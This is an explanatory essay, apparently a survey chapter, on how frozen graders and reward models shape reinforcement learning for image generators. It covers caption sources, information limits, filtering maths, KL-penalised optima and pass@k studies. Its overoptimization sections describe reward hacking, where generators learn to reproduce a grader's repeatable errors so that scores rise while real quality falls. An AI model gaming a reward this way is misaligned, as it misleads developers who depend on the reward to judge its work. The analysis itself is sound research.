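Later models learn less directly from text written by people. According to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), training data grew from 1.2 trillion to about 4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments, and their counterparts for images). The additions include public data for counting and pointing at objects, and more pointing data from an automated pipeline. For the next generation, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B rewrote web captions, working from the original text. For pictures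 of specific things such as landmarks and plants, the developers replaced sparse web captions with descriptions from a language model. They also built a set of 30 million images for reading text, which specialised text-reading models labelled and Qwen2.5-VL corrected, "without any human annotation". So in PromptEcho, an earlier VLM has often rewritten a person's description of a picture before that description affects the reward, and some of the training data never had a description written by a person.

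A few labels are exact without any human judgment. SynthDoG, a program that supplied training data for both Qwen-VL and STEP3-VL-10B, prints known text onto an image, so the correct reading is certain. For real photographs of text, *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* relies on PaddleOCR, a learned text reader.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, apply the same idea to comparisons. They alter a detail in a human caption, for example changing a red fence to blue, then train a single added layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL to score the original above the altered copy, so nobody has to judge the pair. Some of the original captions will be wrong, but in a simplified model the method still recovers the correct order as long as more than half of them are right. On VL-RewardBench, a standard test, the 32-billion-parameter version picked the better of two written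 answers about an image 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. A grader can do without preference labels for this task, though this one still depended on human captions and on a VLM that had learned from many more.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues trained another layer to prefer people's captions over a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on a second benchmark, which is below chance, and tended to choose captions that mentioned more nonexistent objects. The two kinds of caption differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the layer learned all of these differences. The relay view is right about where word meanings come from, but graders also learn patterns from human data that nobody intended as a standard.

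### Does the prompt supply the standard?

A second view is that the prompt sets the standard and the grader only reads the image. Liu and colleagues call the prompt the "ground-truth label" for their reward. Lee, Millon and colleagues make a related distinction in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, which describes the company Krea's family of generators. They regard prompt following and text rendering as more concrete than aesthetics because both "can be checked against the user's stated intent".

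Lettering is the clearest case. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads "RESIDENCY", the sign should show those nine letters. The number of cups is almost as definite. The correct score in such cases doesn't depend on the grader, so someone else can show when the grader has made a mistake.

Most prompts leave a lot unspecified, however, so the grader or its developers have to supply the missing criteria. In *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft team's report on a small, efficient generator, GPT-4.1 interprets each prompt by writing ten criteria for it. The developers add their own standard to every list, that the image should be "structurally coherent and physically plausible". GPT-4.1-mini then scores each image against all eleven criteria. The developers' standard could conflict with a prompt that asks for something implausible, such as a dolphin riding a bicycle.

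Reading the image also involves choices that the prompt doesn't settle. Li and colleagues trained two layers on the same frozen VLM, one with altered captions whose alterations were easy for CLIP to detect and the other with captions from the same set whose alterations were hard to detect. The two layers had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark, 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, one was 6.4 points better on hallucination (details that are not in the image), and the other was 6.6 points better on reasoning. A prompt for three red cups doesn't specify whether a missing cup is worse than an orange one. Which error the grader penalizes more depends on its training data, and this affects which images the generator learns to produce.

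### Is there a truth about visual quality?

The third view is that visual quality has no checkable truth, only proxies. Lee and colleagues call general aesthetic rewards "inherently subjective". A person's rating is direct evidence of that person's taste, but it becomes a proxy when developers use it to predict what someone else will like. Krea collected the human labels for its last round of preference training in house, from people who knew the model's weaknesses. The Qwen team used ratings from annotators for training, a judge trained on artists' labels for one evaluation, and public votes for another. These groups may not like the same pictures.

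The question put to annotators also affects the images a generator learns to produce. Xu and colleagues collected two sets of labels on images from the same pool of generators. For the first, annotators scored single images from 1 to 5 on quality (lighting, colour and texture) and on fidelity (correct structure, physical consistency and the absence of typical AI faults). For the second, they chose between two images by judging the match with the prompt first, then distortion, then texture, then beauty. Xu and colleagues trained one grader on each set and used both graders to train generators. In the sample images they compared, the grader trained on single scores led to better textures and fewer faults.

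They attribute the difference to the scale, since a score records how good an image is, while a choice records only which of two is better. The order of priorities may also have contributed. A preference can reflect a missing object in one pair and a nicer texture in the next, although both images usually matched the prompt when they came from strong generators.

Some of what people call quality is a matter of fact rather than taste. An ordinary portrait with six fingers on one hand is wrong even if the viewer doesn't mind. Human labels can capture such errors, as the fidelity scores do, and so support the third sense of ground truth, accuracy about the world. Lee and colleagues found that general-purpose VLMs often missed extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text that were obvious to people, so the team trained a separate grader to detect them. The VLMs probably miss extra fingers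 because web photographs seldom show six-fingered hands, so people writing captions have little reason to mention the number of fingers. If so, more captions of real photographs would not help much, and developers would need labels on generated images.

A reference image can provide a standard when only one appearance is correct. The Qwen team's model can also edit photographs, and an edited portrait should still show the same person. Xu and colleagues found that their VLM grader couldn't reliably detect small changes to a face, so they added a face-recognition model that compares the result with the original photograph. The standard is a real image, although the comparison is learned. This approach doesn't suit the prompt about cups, because many images would be correct and comparing with any one of them would penalise the others. Adversarial rewards avoid that problem by comparing generated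 images with a collection of reference images, but they provide less information about any particular prompt.

### What a frozen grader can't add

Suppose a bridge opened last month, and neither the generator's training data nor the grader's contains a picture or description of it. Reinforcement learning can't teach the generator what the bridge looks like, because training uses only the two models, the prompts and random noise, none of which contains that information.

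Information theory makes the argument precise. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Let W stand for the facts about the world, G₀ for the starting generator, V for the frozen grader, C for the fixed set of prompts and G₁ for the trained generator. The random numbers used in training don't depend on W, so a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

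I(W; G₁) ≤ I(W; G₀, V, C)

The trained generator can't contain more information about the world than the starting generator, the grader and the prompts contain together. This limit holds only if no information enters from any other source. For example, if a developer lets people vote on eight versions of the trained generator and keeps the winner, the choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits from outside. New preference labels or new prompts from users can add far more.

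The inequality allows the generator itself to gain information. If the grader's training data included the bridge and the generator's did not, rewards could in principle move the generator towards the right shape, because the information in V counts on the right-hand side. A generator can also lose information during training. Xu and colleagues trained a generator without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. The reward rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost the ability to depict celebrities and work in particular styles.

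Mutual information also counts information that a model contains but can't readily use. Li and colleagues' experiments show this, although their task was judging written answers about images. When the frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose between two answers by the probability it gave each, it was right 52.5% of the time on VL-RewardBench, close to chance. A single layer trained on the model's internal state, six layers below the top, was right 68.0% of the time. Much of the relevant information was already in the network, but the output probabilities barely reflected it.

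They used labelled comparisons only to choose which layer of the VLM to read from. This VLM has 36 layers, so the choice conveyed at most log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. Reading from the chosen layer instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the same benchmark they used to choose it. A very small amount of outside information can therefore make much more of a model's existing information usable. Reinforcement learning may do something similar for a generator that can already draw three cups, but not reliably. So although the information argument rules out learning about the new bridge, the generator might still learn to count.

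### The bootstrapping dilemma

Developers can get around the limits of a frozen grader by training a better one, but the training data often comes from other VLMs. In *VL-GENRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe this circular problem as "ouroboros-like", because a strong VLM needs good training data, which takes either a strong VLM or a lot of human work to produce. A model that learns only from other VLMs' data may keep their biases.

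Errors can also grow through the grader's training data. Graders learn from examples of right and wrong answers. A VLM often writes the wrong answers, which contain its typical mistakes, such as objects that aren't in the picture or incorrect counts. If the examples are labeled only "yes" or "no", the grader may learn to make these mistakes instead of rejecting them.

Their remedy is an object detector. A weak VLM answers a question about an image, and a VLM lists the objects that the answer mentions. The detector lists the objects in the image. If the answer mentions a lion and the detector finds only giraffes, the developers add the answer to the training data as a wrong one. If every object is present, a stronger VLM checks whether the answer may be right, and the developers replace it if so. They create more wrong answers by changing objects in correct ones, and have a strong VLM explain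 why each answer is right or wrong.

The detector is a learned model too. If it overlooks a real lion in long grass, a correct answer is marked wrong. Its advantage is that its errors should differ from a VLM's, because it learned mainly from boxes that people drew around objects rather than from captions. The errors are only partly independent, though, since Qwen2.5-VL was also trained on public object-detection datasets.

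Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on generated images. They generated 12 images per GenEval-style prompt with Qwen-Image and used OWLv2, an open object detector, to pass or fail each one. They then trained a layer on 3,000 pairs of one passing and one failing image. On 160 new and difficult prompts, an image chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. The image the layer picked passed 5.4 points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 10.3. Layers trained without the detector, on images made from original and altered prompts, gained only 2.5 points. The grader had evidently learned from the detector. But OWLv2 also judged the test images, so the gain measures agreement with the detector, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

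An instrument like this supports the first sense of ground truth, but only for the properties it can detect, which here were presence, number, colour and position. A text reader does the same for lettering, but neither can show whether people will like the image.

VLMs have kept improving despite this dilemma. Qwen3-VL trained on many captions that Qwen2.5-VL had rewritten, yet it is the stronger model. Qwen2.5-VL used the original web text and images that people had published, so new information kept entering the process. The greater danger is an error that the old model, the new model and their test all share, because nothing in the process would reveal it.

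### What recent systems rely on

Published accounts of recent generators show very different mixtures of these sources.

| System | Prompts for reinforcement learning | Where the standard comes from | What computes the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image with PromptEcho | Captions by Qwen3-VL-32B | The prompt | The same Qwen3-VL-32B, frozen |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | A filtered pool covering portraits, landscapes, lettering and other categories | The prompt, human scores for aesthetics and portraits, and the original photograph for faces in edits | Fine-tuned Qwen VLMs and a face-recognition model |
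| Lens | 8,406 prompts by GPT-4.1 | Ten criteria per prompt by GPT-4.1 and one by the developers | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Krea 2 | A broad pool, adjusted according to reward statistics | Human choices for aesthetics, and requirements derived from each prompt | Separate graders for aesthetics, prompt following, lettering and structural faults |

Lens uses the least direct human judgment of the three complete systems. Its developers listed subjects and wrote the instructions for GPT-4.1, but nobody scored the images during reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 also wrote the captions, which averaged 109 words, for all 800 million images in the first stage of training. The generator therefore learned its vocabulary from the same model that later wrote its prompts and most of the criteria for judging its images.

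The resulting generator still scored 93.0% on GenEval, whose detector was not used in the reward. With a quarter of the prompts, it scored 91.6%. Leaving out the prompts about text lowered the score on one text-rendering benchmark from 0.869 to 0.832. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader in each case, so these differences came from the prompts, which determine how much the generator learns from a grader.

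Krea relies more on people and on records of the real world. Its developers tried to exclude AI-generated pictures from the first stage of training, because even a small proportion biased the results. They gave the captioning model the output of a text reader and any available metadata, such as camera settings and the names of known subjects. A name can supply a fact that the model could not have worked out from the picture. Preference training started with synthetic pairs and then used only human labels. Lee and colleagues used learned quality scores only to remove extremely poor training images, because filtering by such scores may reject motion blur that a photographer intended.

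Some of these sources are less independent than they look because they share components. Krea 2 and Qwen-Image-2.0 both use Qwen3-VL to turn the prompt into the vectors that guide the generator, and the Qwen team's graders are also Qwen VLMs. If these models represent two different prompts in nearly the same way, the generator will have trouble distinguishing them and the grader may not penalise the confusion. None of the reports measures how often this happens.

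*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes an automated system for handling failures, including those that reinforcement learning can't fix. It collects failures from evaluations and user feedback and sorts them by cause. Failures to follow instructions or match preferences lead to changes in the reward. If the generator has the ability but misunderstood the request, the system improves the way it rewrites prompts. If the generator lacks knowledge, the system checks whether that kind of image is scarce in the training data, then assembles more pretraining examples, which people review and filter.

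## How can an imperfect grader improve a generator, and when does it stop?

A generator that draws three red cups correctly in 30% of its attempts can do the task, but not reliably. Training it with a grader that recognises the correct images can make them more common, even if the grader makes some mistakes. How much the generator improves depends on how often the grader errs and, even more, on whether the generator can learn to produce the images that the grader misjudges.

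### Making and checking

Checking a result is often easier than producing it, as with a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. To draw the cups, a generator has to determine their number, colour and position together while it removes noise, whereas a grader only has to count them in the finished picture.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task with known correct answers. When the network gave a single answer per matrix, it was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was accurate for only 19.2%. The network often produced a correct answer without ranking it first, so any improvement had to come from a better checker.

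For language models, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the benefit of checking as the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of generator f, and let f_g be the same generator after the scores of grader g have reweighted its outputs, for example by discarding everything below a threshold. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

For a positive gap to improve the generator, the outputs must vary in quality, the scores must carry information about that quality, and training must closely reproduce the reweighted outputs.

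### Filtering with a grader that makes mistakes

Suppose a generator gets 30 out of 100 images right, and the grader accepts 90% of the right images and 20% of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts 27 right images and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted images are right. If the generator learns to produce images like the accepted ones, its success rate rises from 30% to about 66%, even though the grader accepted some wrong images.

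Filtering multiplies the odds of right to wrong images by the ratio of the grader's acceptance rate for right images to its rate for wrong ones, here 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Any ratio above 1 gives some improvement.

Filtering again with the same fixed grader adds nothing, because the 14 wrong images that passed once will pass again. A generator that has fully learned the accepted images produces only images that the grader accepts. A second grader with the same error rates but independent mistakes would keep 24.3 of the 27 right images and 2.8 of the 14 wrong ones, so about 90% of the remaining images would be right.

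Real checks fall between these extremes. Song and colleagues had the largest Qwen-2 language model check its own answers in three ways. Filtering with any one check raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7. They also retrained Qwen-1.5 models for several rounds on the models' own filtered answers to school mathematics problems. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. The models also became less likely to get at least one of many attempts right, which suggests the filter had removed some rare correct answers along with the errors.

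Some tasks had no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than one point for Qwen-2 models of four sizes, although the largest answered 41% correctly. As with the new bridge, a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%, while the smaller ones gained essentially nothing. Checking a sudoku is easy in principle, but the smaller models couldn't do it. By the same reasoning, a VLM can improve a generator's counting only if it can count the cups in that generator's pictures.

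The acceptance rates won't stay at 90% and 20% either. When Song and colleagues paired different generators and graders, the gap grew with the grader's capability and shrank with the generator's, because a stronger generator's errors are harder to spot.

### The generator has to produce some good images first

If 1% of the images are right, the same filter raises the share to just 4.3%. About 79% of groups of 24 images would contain no right image for the grader to favour.

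Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a formal account of this requirement, which they call coverage. They study sharpening, in which a language model shifts probability towards the answers that it already rates highest. This creates no new information. It makes existing information easier to use, since finding a model's most probable answer can be computationally intractable while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. For methods that only sample and score, they prove that the number of samples needed can grow in proportion to the average of

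1 / (starting probability of the best answer)

This is about 3.3 if the best answer has a probability of 30%, and 10,000 if the probability is one in 10,000. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better in theory, under extra assumptions about the model's structure.

The theorems guarantee that a model will find the answers it rates highest, which are not necessarily correct. Sharpening also aims at one best answer per prompt. That suits arithmetic, but an image generator asked for three cups would be of little use if it drew the same picture every time.

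### What a model learns from filtered data

Feng and colleagues ask when a new model trained only on filtered synthetic data will be accurate. Let φ be the share of right examples that the grader accepts and ψ the share of wrong ones. Their theorem gives a breakdown point for the error rate of the original generator:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2, the breakdown point p* is about 0.82. The example generator is wrong 70% of the time, which is below p*, so the theorem predicts a new model with 100% accuracy. Without the filter, the breakdown point would be 0.5 and the new model would get everything wrong.

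The 100% here and the 66% above rest on different assumptions. The theorem covers a simple classifier that chooses between two labels, with unlimited data and a grader that judges each example independently. As long as right labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples, the errors average out and the classifier finds the correct boundary. An image generator learns to reproduce the whole distribution, including the wrong third, so 66% is the safer prediction for a generator. Even for classifiers, more data doesn't always help. In simulations with one of the weaker graders, about 10,000 accepted examples gave better results than larger sets.

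The breakdown point is also useful because developers can estimate it before training. In one test, graders selected from news summaries written by Llama-2, and the selected summaries were used for training. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Llama-2's own selection worked better, and the estimated breakdown points had predicted this order. A grader's usefulness depends on how well it separates right from wrong in the particular generator's output. That could help explain why the largest Qwen3-VL grader was not the best for BAGEL.

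### The KL-penalised optimum

Filtering either keeps an image or discards it, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights images gradually. With β as the strength of the penalty and p₀ as the starting generator, the distribution that maximises the penalised objective for a given prompt is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for image x and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes

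β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest, at zero, when p equals p*.

Repeated selection leads to the same formula. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when people pick their favourite from several generated images and the next generator trains on the picks. They assume the chance of picking an image is proportional to exp(r(x)) and that each new generator fits the picks perfectly. With very many candidates per choice, each round multiplies an image's probability by exp(r(x)), up to a constant. After t rounds, the result is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t. With only K candidates, one round can multiply an image's probability by at most K, so a small K slows the process.

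If accepted images in the example have a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, the share of right images is 45% at β = 1, 63% at β = 0.3 and 66% at β = 0.1. As β decreases, the share keeps rising toward the result of filtering, because the formula treats all accepted images alike.

In a variant of this example, 1 of the 14 points of wrong images that the grader accepts scores 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because an odd glaze on the cups raises the grader's score. The acceptance rates are the same as before.

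| β | Equivalent rounds of selection | Right images | Images scoring 1.5 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 2.6% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | about 3 | 57% | 11% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14% | 79% | 1.39 | 3.30 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 1.50 | 4.59 |

The share of right images peaks at about 57%, close to β = 0.3, and then collapses while the average reward keeps rising.

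At the start, whether the generator improves depends on average rewards. Right images average 0.90 and wrong ones about 0.21, so a mild preference for high rewards favours right images. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring images dominate the output, whatever the averages are. An image that scores 1.5 gains an extra factor of exp(0.5/β) over an ordinary accepted image, which is 1.6 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. If the highest-scoring images are wrong, a grader that is right about most images can therefore still lead the generator to produce almost only wrong ones.

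Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which repeated selection converges to the highest-reward outputs that the starting generator could produce and the spread of rewards shrinks to zero. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

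In one run, mixing in real pictures, which made up two thirds of the training data, kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and levelled off. But a later paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a CIFAR-10 generator when some of the selections were malicious.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

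The fall in the example depends on an error that the generator can repeat. If the grader's errors were instead independent each time it graded an image, it might accept any right image with probability 90% and any wrong one with probability 20%. The expected rewards would then be 0.9 and 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the optimum would have 99.8% right images. When the errors were fixed, the share of right images stopped at 66%, even though the error rates were the same.

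*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar result for training with group-relative advantages. With yes-or-no rewards and random errors, the average advantage of a right output exceeds that of a wrong one by

J / σ, with J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the example, J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 and σ is about 0.49, so the difference is about 1.42. A positive J makes right outputs more common, a J of zero gives no direction, and a negative J makes training favour wrong outputs.

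A review of such studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the harm from a grader's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly delay learning, while false acceptances that the model can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so the evidence applies to images only by analogy.

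A generator can learn to exploit a grader's error even if the images that trigger it are rare at first. An image type that makes up 1% of samples at the start appears in about 21% of groups of 24. It also needs only a slightly higher score than the other images, because the group-relative advantage magnifies small differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that this magnification is a problem with CLIP and the preference reward model HPSv2.1, which give very similar scores to images from the same prompt.

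### The measured rise and fall

The classic measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting one large grader, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for people. They trained smaller "proxy" graders on its choices, optimised a language model against the proxies, and tracked the score from the large "gold" grader. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

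- choosing the best of n answers: R = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes the damage from further optimisation. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence.

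Random noise alone can't explain these curves. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, quality still rises, on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its score is no longer reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, gives the same explanation for current systems.

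In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty did protect image quality in the Flow-GRPO experiment, but that experiment compared runs with the same reward rather than the same divergence, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

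*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate grader, so removing the grader doesn't prevent overoptimization. But performance doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of selection methods that also found steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement under different conditions.

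Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the possible gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among outputs, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the grader's errors.

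Their experiments with text used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to it, 500 times as much data would increase the gain by only about 40%. The trend also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. These tests selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a generator. The theory assumes that all information about quality comes from the comparisons. For a VLM with no preference training, M = 0 and the predicted gain is zero, yet such graders do improve generators, because they have already learned about images from other data.

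For image generators, the measured curves are shorter and less uniform. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on the CLIP score alone and tracked three other learned scores. ICT measures how well the image matches the text, and HPS and HP predict people's preferences.

| Change from the starting generator | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
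|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The preference scores were flat at first and then fell, while the match with the prompt kept improving on both measures. Whether this generator had passed its peak after 400 steps depends on whether ground truth means people's preferences or the match with the prompt. CLIP predicted preferences poorly from the beginning. In the same paper, it matched people's choices 60% of the time, compared with 88% for HP.

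*ReDiF* (2025) describes training Stable Diffusion v1.5 to produce images in 5 steps instead of 50, with rewards from frozen image encoders. Between the 12th and 17th of 20 passes, the images stopped improving but did not get worse, while the reward stayed high or kept rising. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), Flow-GRPO training with either of the two preference reward models eventually made the images visibly worse.

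*Z-Reward* (2026) is a more favourable case. Rewards for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility all rose steadily on held-out prompts, and people preferred the trained generator's images in blind comparisons. Realism and aesthetics improved fastest at first, while prompt match and plausibility improved more slowly. A run that ended before quality peaked would show the same pattern, so the result shows that the grader was useful during this run, but not what would happen in a longer one.

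## Does the grader teach the task, or does the generator copy data?

An imperfect grader can make a generator draw three red cups more reliably. In a 2023 blog post about their experiments, Black and colleagues claimed more broadly that training on rewards "goes beyond pattern-matching" and doesn't necessarily need any training data. On this view, a generator trained with a grader learns the task itself instead of learning to copy, as it does in ordinary training.

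The two kinds of training reward different things. Ordinary training can at best produce a generator that reproduces the dataset's distribution. If a website labelled a photograph of four cups "three red cups", the loss pushes the generator towards drawing four cups for that caption.

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward r(x, c) over the generator's own images, which include no existing pictures. If the prompt asks for three red cups left of a blue book, any image that shows this can earn full reward, even if nobody has photographed such a scene. Developers can therefore train on prompts that have no matching picture. The generator also gets feedback on its own typical mistakes, which a collection of photographs doesn't contain.

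The difference doesn't depend on the form of the update. Black and colleagues also tried reward-weighted regression, in which the generator does copy images, but they are its own. This method applies the ordinary denoising loss to those images and weights each one by its reward. It worked less well than their main method.

### The Berkeley experiment

Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and first chose compressed file size as the goal, because captions rarely mention it and users therefore can't request it in a prompt. They fixed the resolution at 512 × 512 pixels and used prompts that each named one of 398 animals. The generator removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals when rewarded for small files, and added sharp edges and fine noise when rewarded for large ones.

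The generator did not learn this goal from any caption, which is good evidence for the claim. The methods it used to reach the goal were less new, since plain backgrounds and smooth surfaces are common in web pictures, and a user could have asked for a plain background in the prompt.

The experiment that used LLaVA's descriptions for the reward combined the 45 animals with three activities (riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes) to make 135 prompts, many of which the starting generator drew badly. In each round, the generator produced 256 images, and the software compared each image's reward with a running average for the same prompt before updating the generator.

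Some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", had no successes before training. Black and colleagues argue that this prompt would probably never have improved on its own, because there was no success to reward. It improved because the generator was learning from the other prompts at the same time.

The effects also reached prompts outside the training set. In sample pictures, the trained generator drew a capybara washing dishes and a duck taking an exam, although neither capybaras nor exams were in the 135 training prompts. Black and colleagues measured transfer only for a different reward, a predictor of aesthetic ratings. That gain carried over very well to 38 new animals and less well to 50 everyday objects.

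But "new" here means new to the reinforcement stage. Stable Diffusion had already learned from captioned images what many animals, bicycles and sinks look like. The drift towards cartoons, the most visible side effect of the reinforcement training, may also come from the pretraining data. Black and colleagues suggest in the blog post that the generator was "leveraging what it already knows".

### Does reinforcement add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

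Reinforcement may only strengthen what a generator already sometimes produces. Researchers have debated this for language models, usually testing it by giving the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. In the results so far, as summarised in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), the trained model does better when each gets one attempt, the original often catches up when both get many, and some models trained for longer have solved new problems.

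The measure in these tests is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If m of n generated images are correct, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. With 2 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is about 6% and pass@8 is about 44%. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at a large k stays where it was.

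Zhang and Liu (2026) ran this test in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public version trained with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval check. They generated 32 images from each model for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, none of which appeared in training, and required exact object counts.

| GenEval task | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@32 before | pass@32 after | Starting images needed to match one trained image |
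|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% | More than 128 |
| Two coloured objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% | 8 |

For the first four tasks, the starting generator could already solve 347 of 353 prompts within 32 attempts. Reinforcement mostly made those successes more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Only six prompts remained unsolved, so these tasks can't show that reinforcement is unable to add abilities. They do show that ordinary training had taught the generator to do more than copy, since it could solve nearly all the prompts before it received any reward.

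Position is different. The starting generator never solved 31 of the 100 position prompts in 32 attempts each, and the trained one solved them 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking. But a prompt with a true success rate of several percent can easily fail 32 times in a row. When they drew 128 images from the starting generator for each of the 31 prompts, 56 of the 3,968 images (about 1.4%) contained both objects in the requested arrangement, so the generator could already produce these layouts, though rarely.

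The more persuasive evidence is that a position prompt's final success rate hardly depended on its initial one. Position prompts that the starting generator had solved 0, 1–2, 3–8 or 9–16 times in 32 attempts ended at 93%, 91%, 97% and 95%, respectively. For the other five tasks, the same groups ended at 31%, 44%, 82% and 93%. If training only made each prompt's own successes more frequent, the position prompts would not have reached such similar rates.

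Zhang and Liu attribute the difference to the weights that all prompts share. In the starting generator, words such as "left of" usually had little effect on where objects were drawn. When it happened to get one arrangement right, the reward strengthened a link between the words and the layout, which could also improve images for other prompts. Black and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the dolphin. For this to work, many prompts must fail for the same reason, the generator must succeed on some of them, and training must include enough of them. Position prompts made up 41% of those sampled in training.

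Bhatnagar tested the same trained generator on 398 new prompts and had people judge the images. On prompts that didn't mention position, a single image from the trained generator was correct 75.9% of the time, about as often as a person found a correct image among the first three from the starting generator (76.2%). On position prompts, a single image from the trained generator was correct 92.4% of the time, while a person found a correct image among eight from the starting generator for 51.9% of prompts. One person looked through each series in order, which may have favoured the starting generator, so the method is unlikely to explain the gap on position.

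Within 128 attempts, the trained generator solved 20 prompts that the starting generator did not. With 1,024 attempts, the starting generator solved 10 of these. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. Sampling can't prove that the starting generator would never produce an image that matches these prompts, but a user isn't going to look through a thousand images to find one that does.

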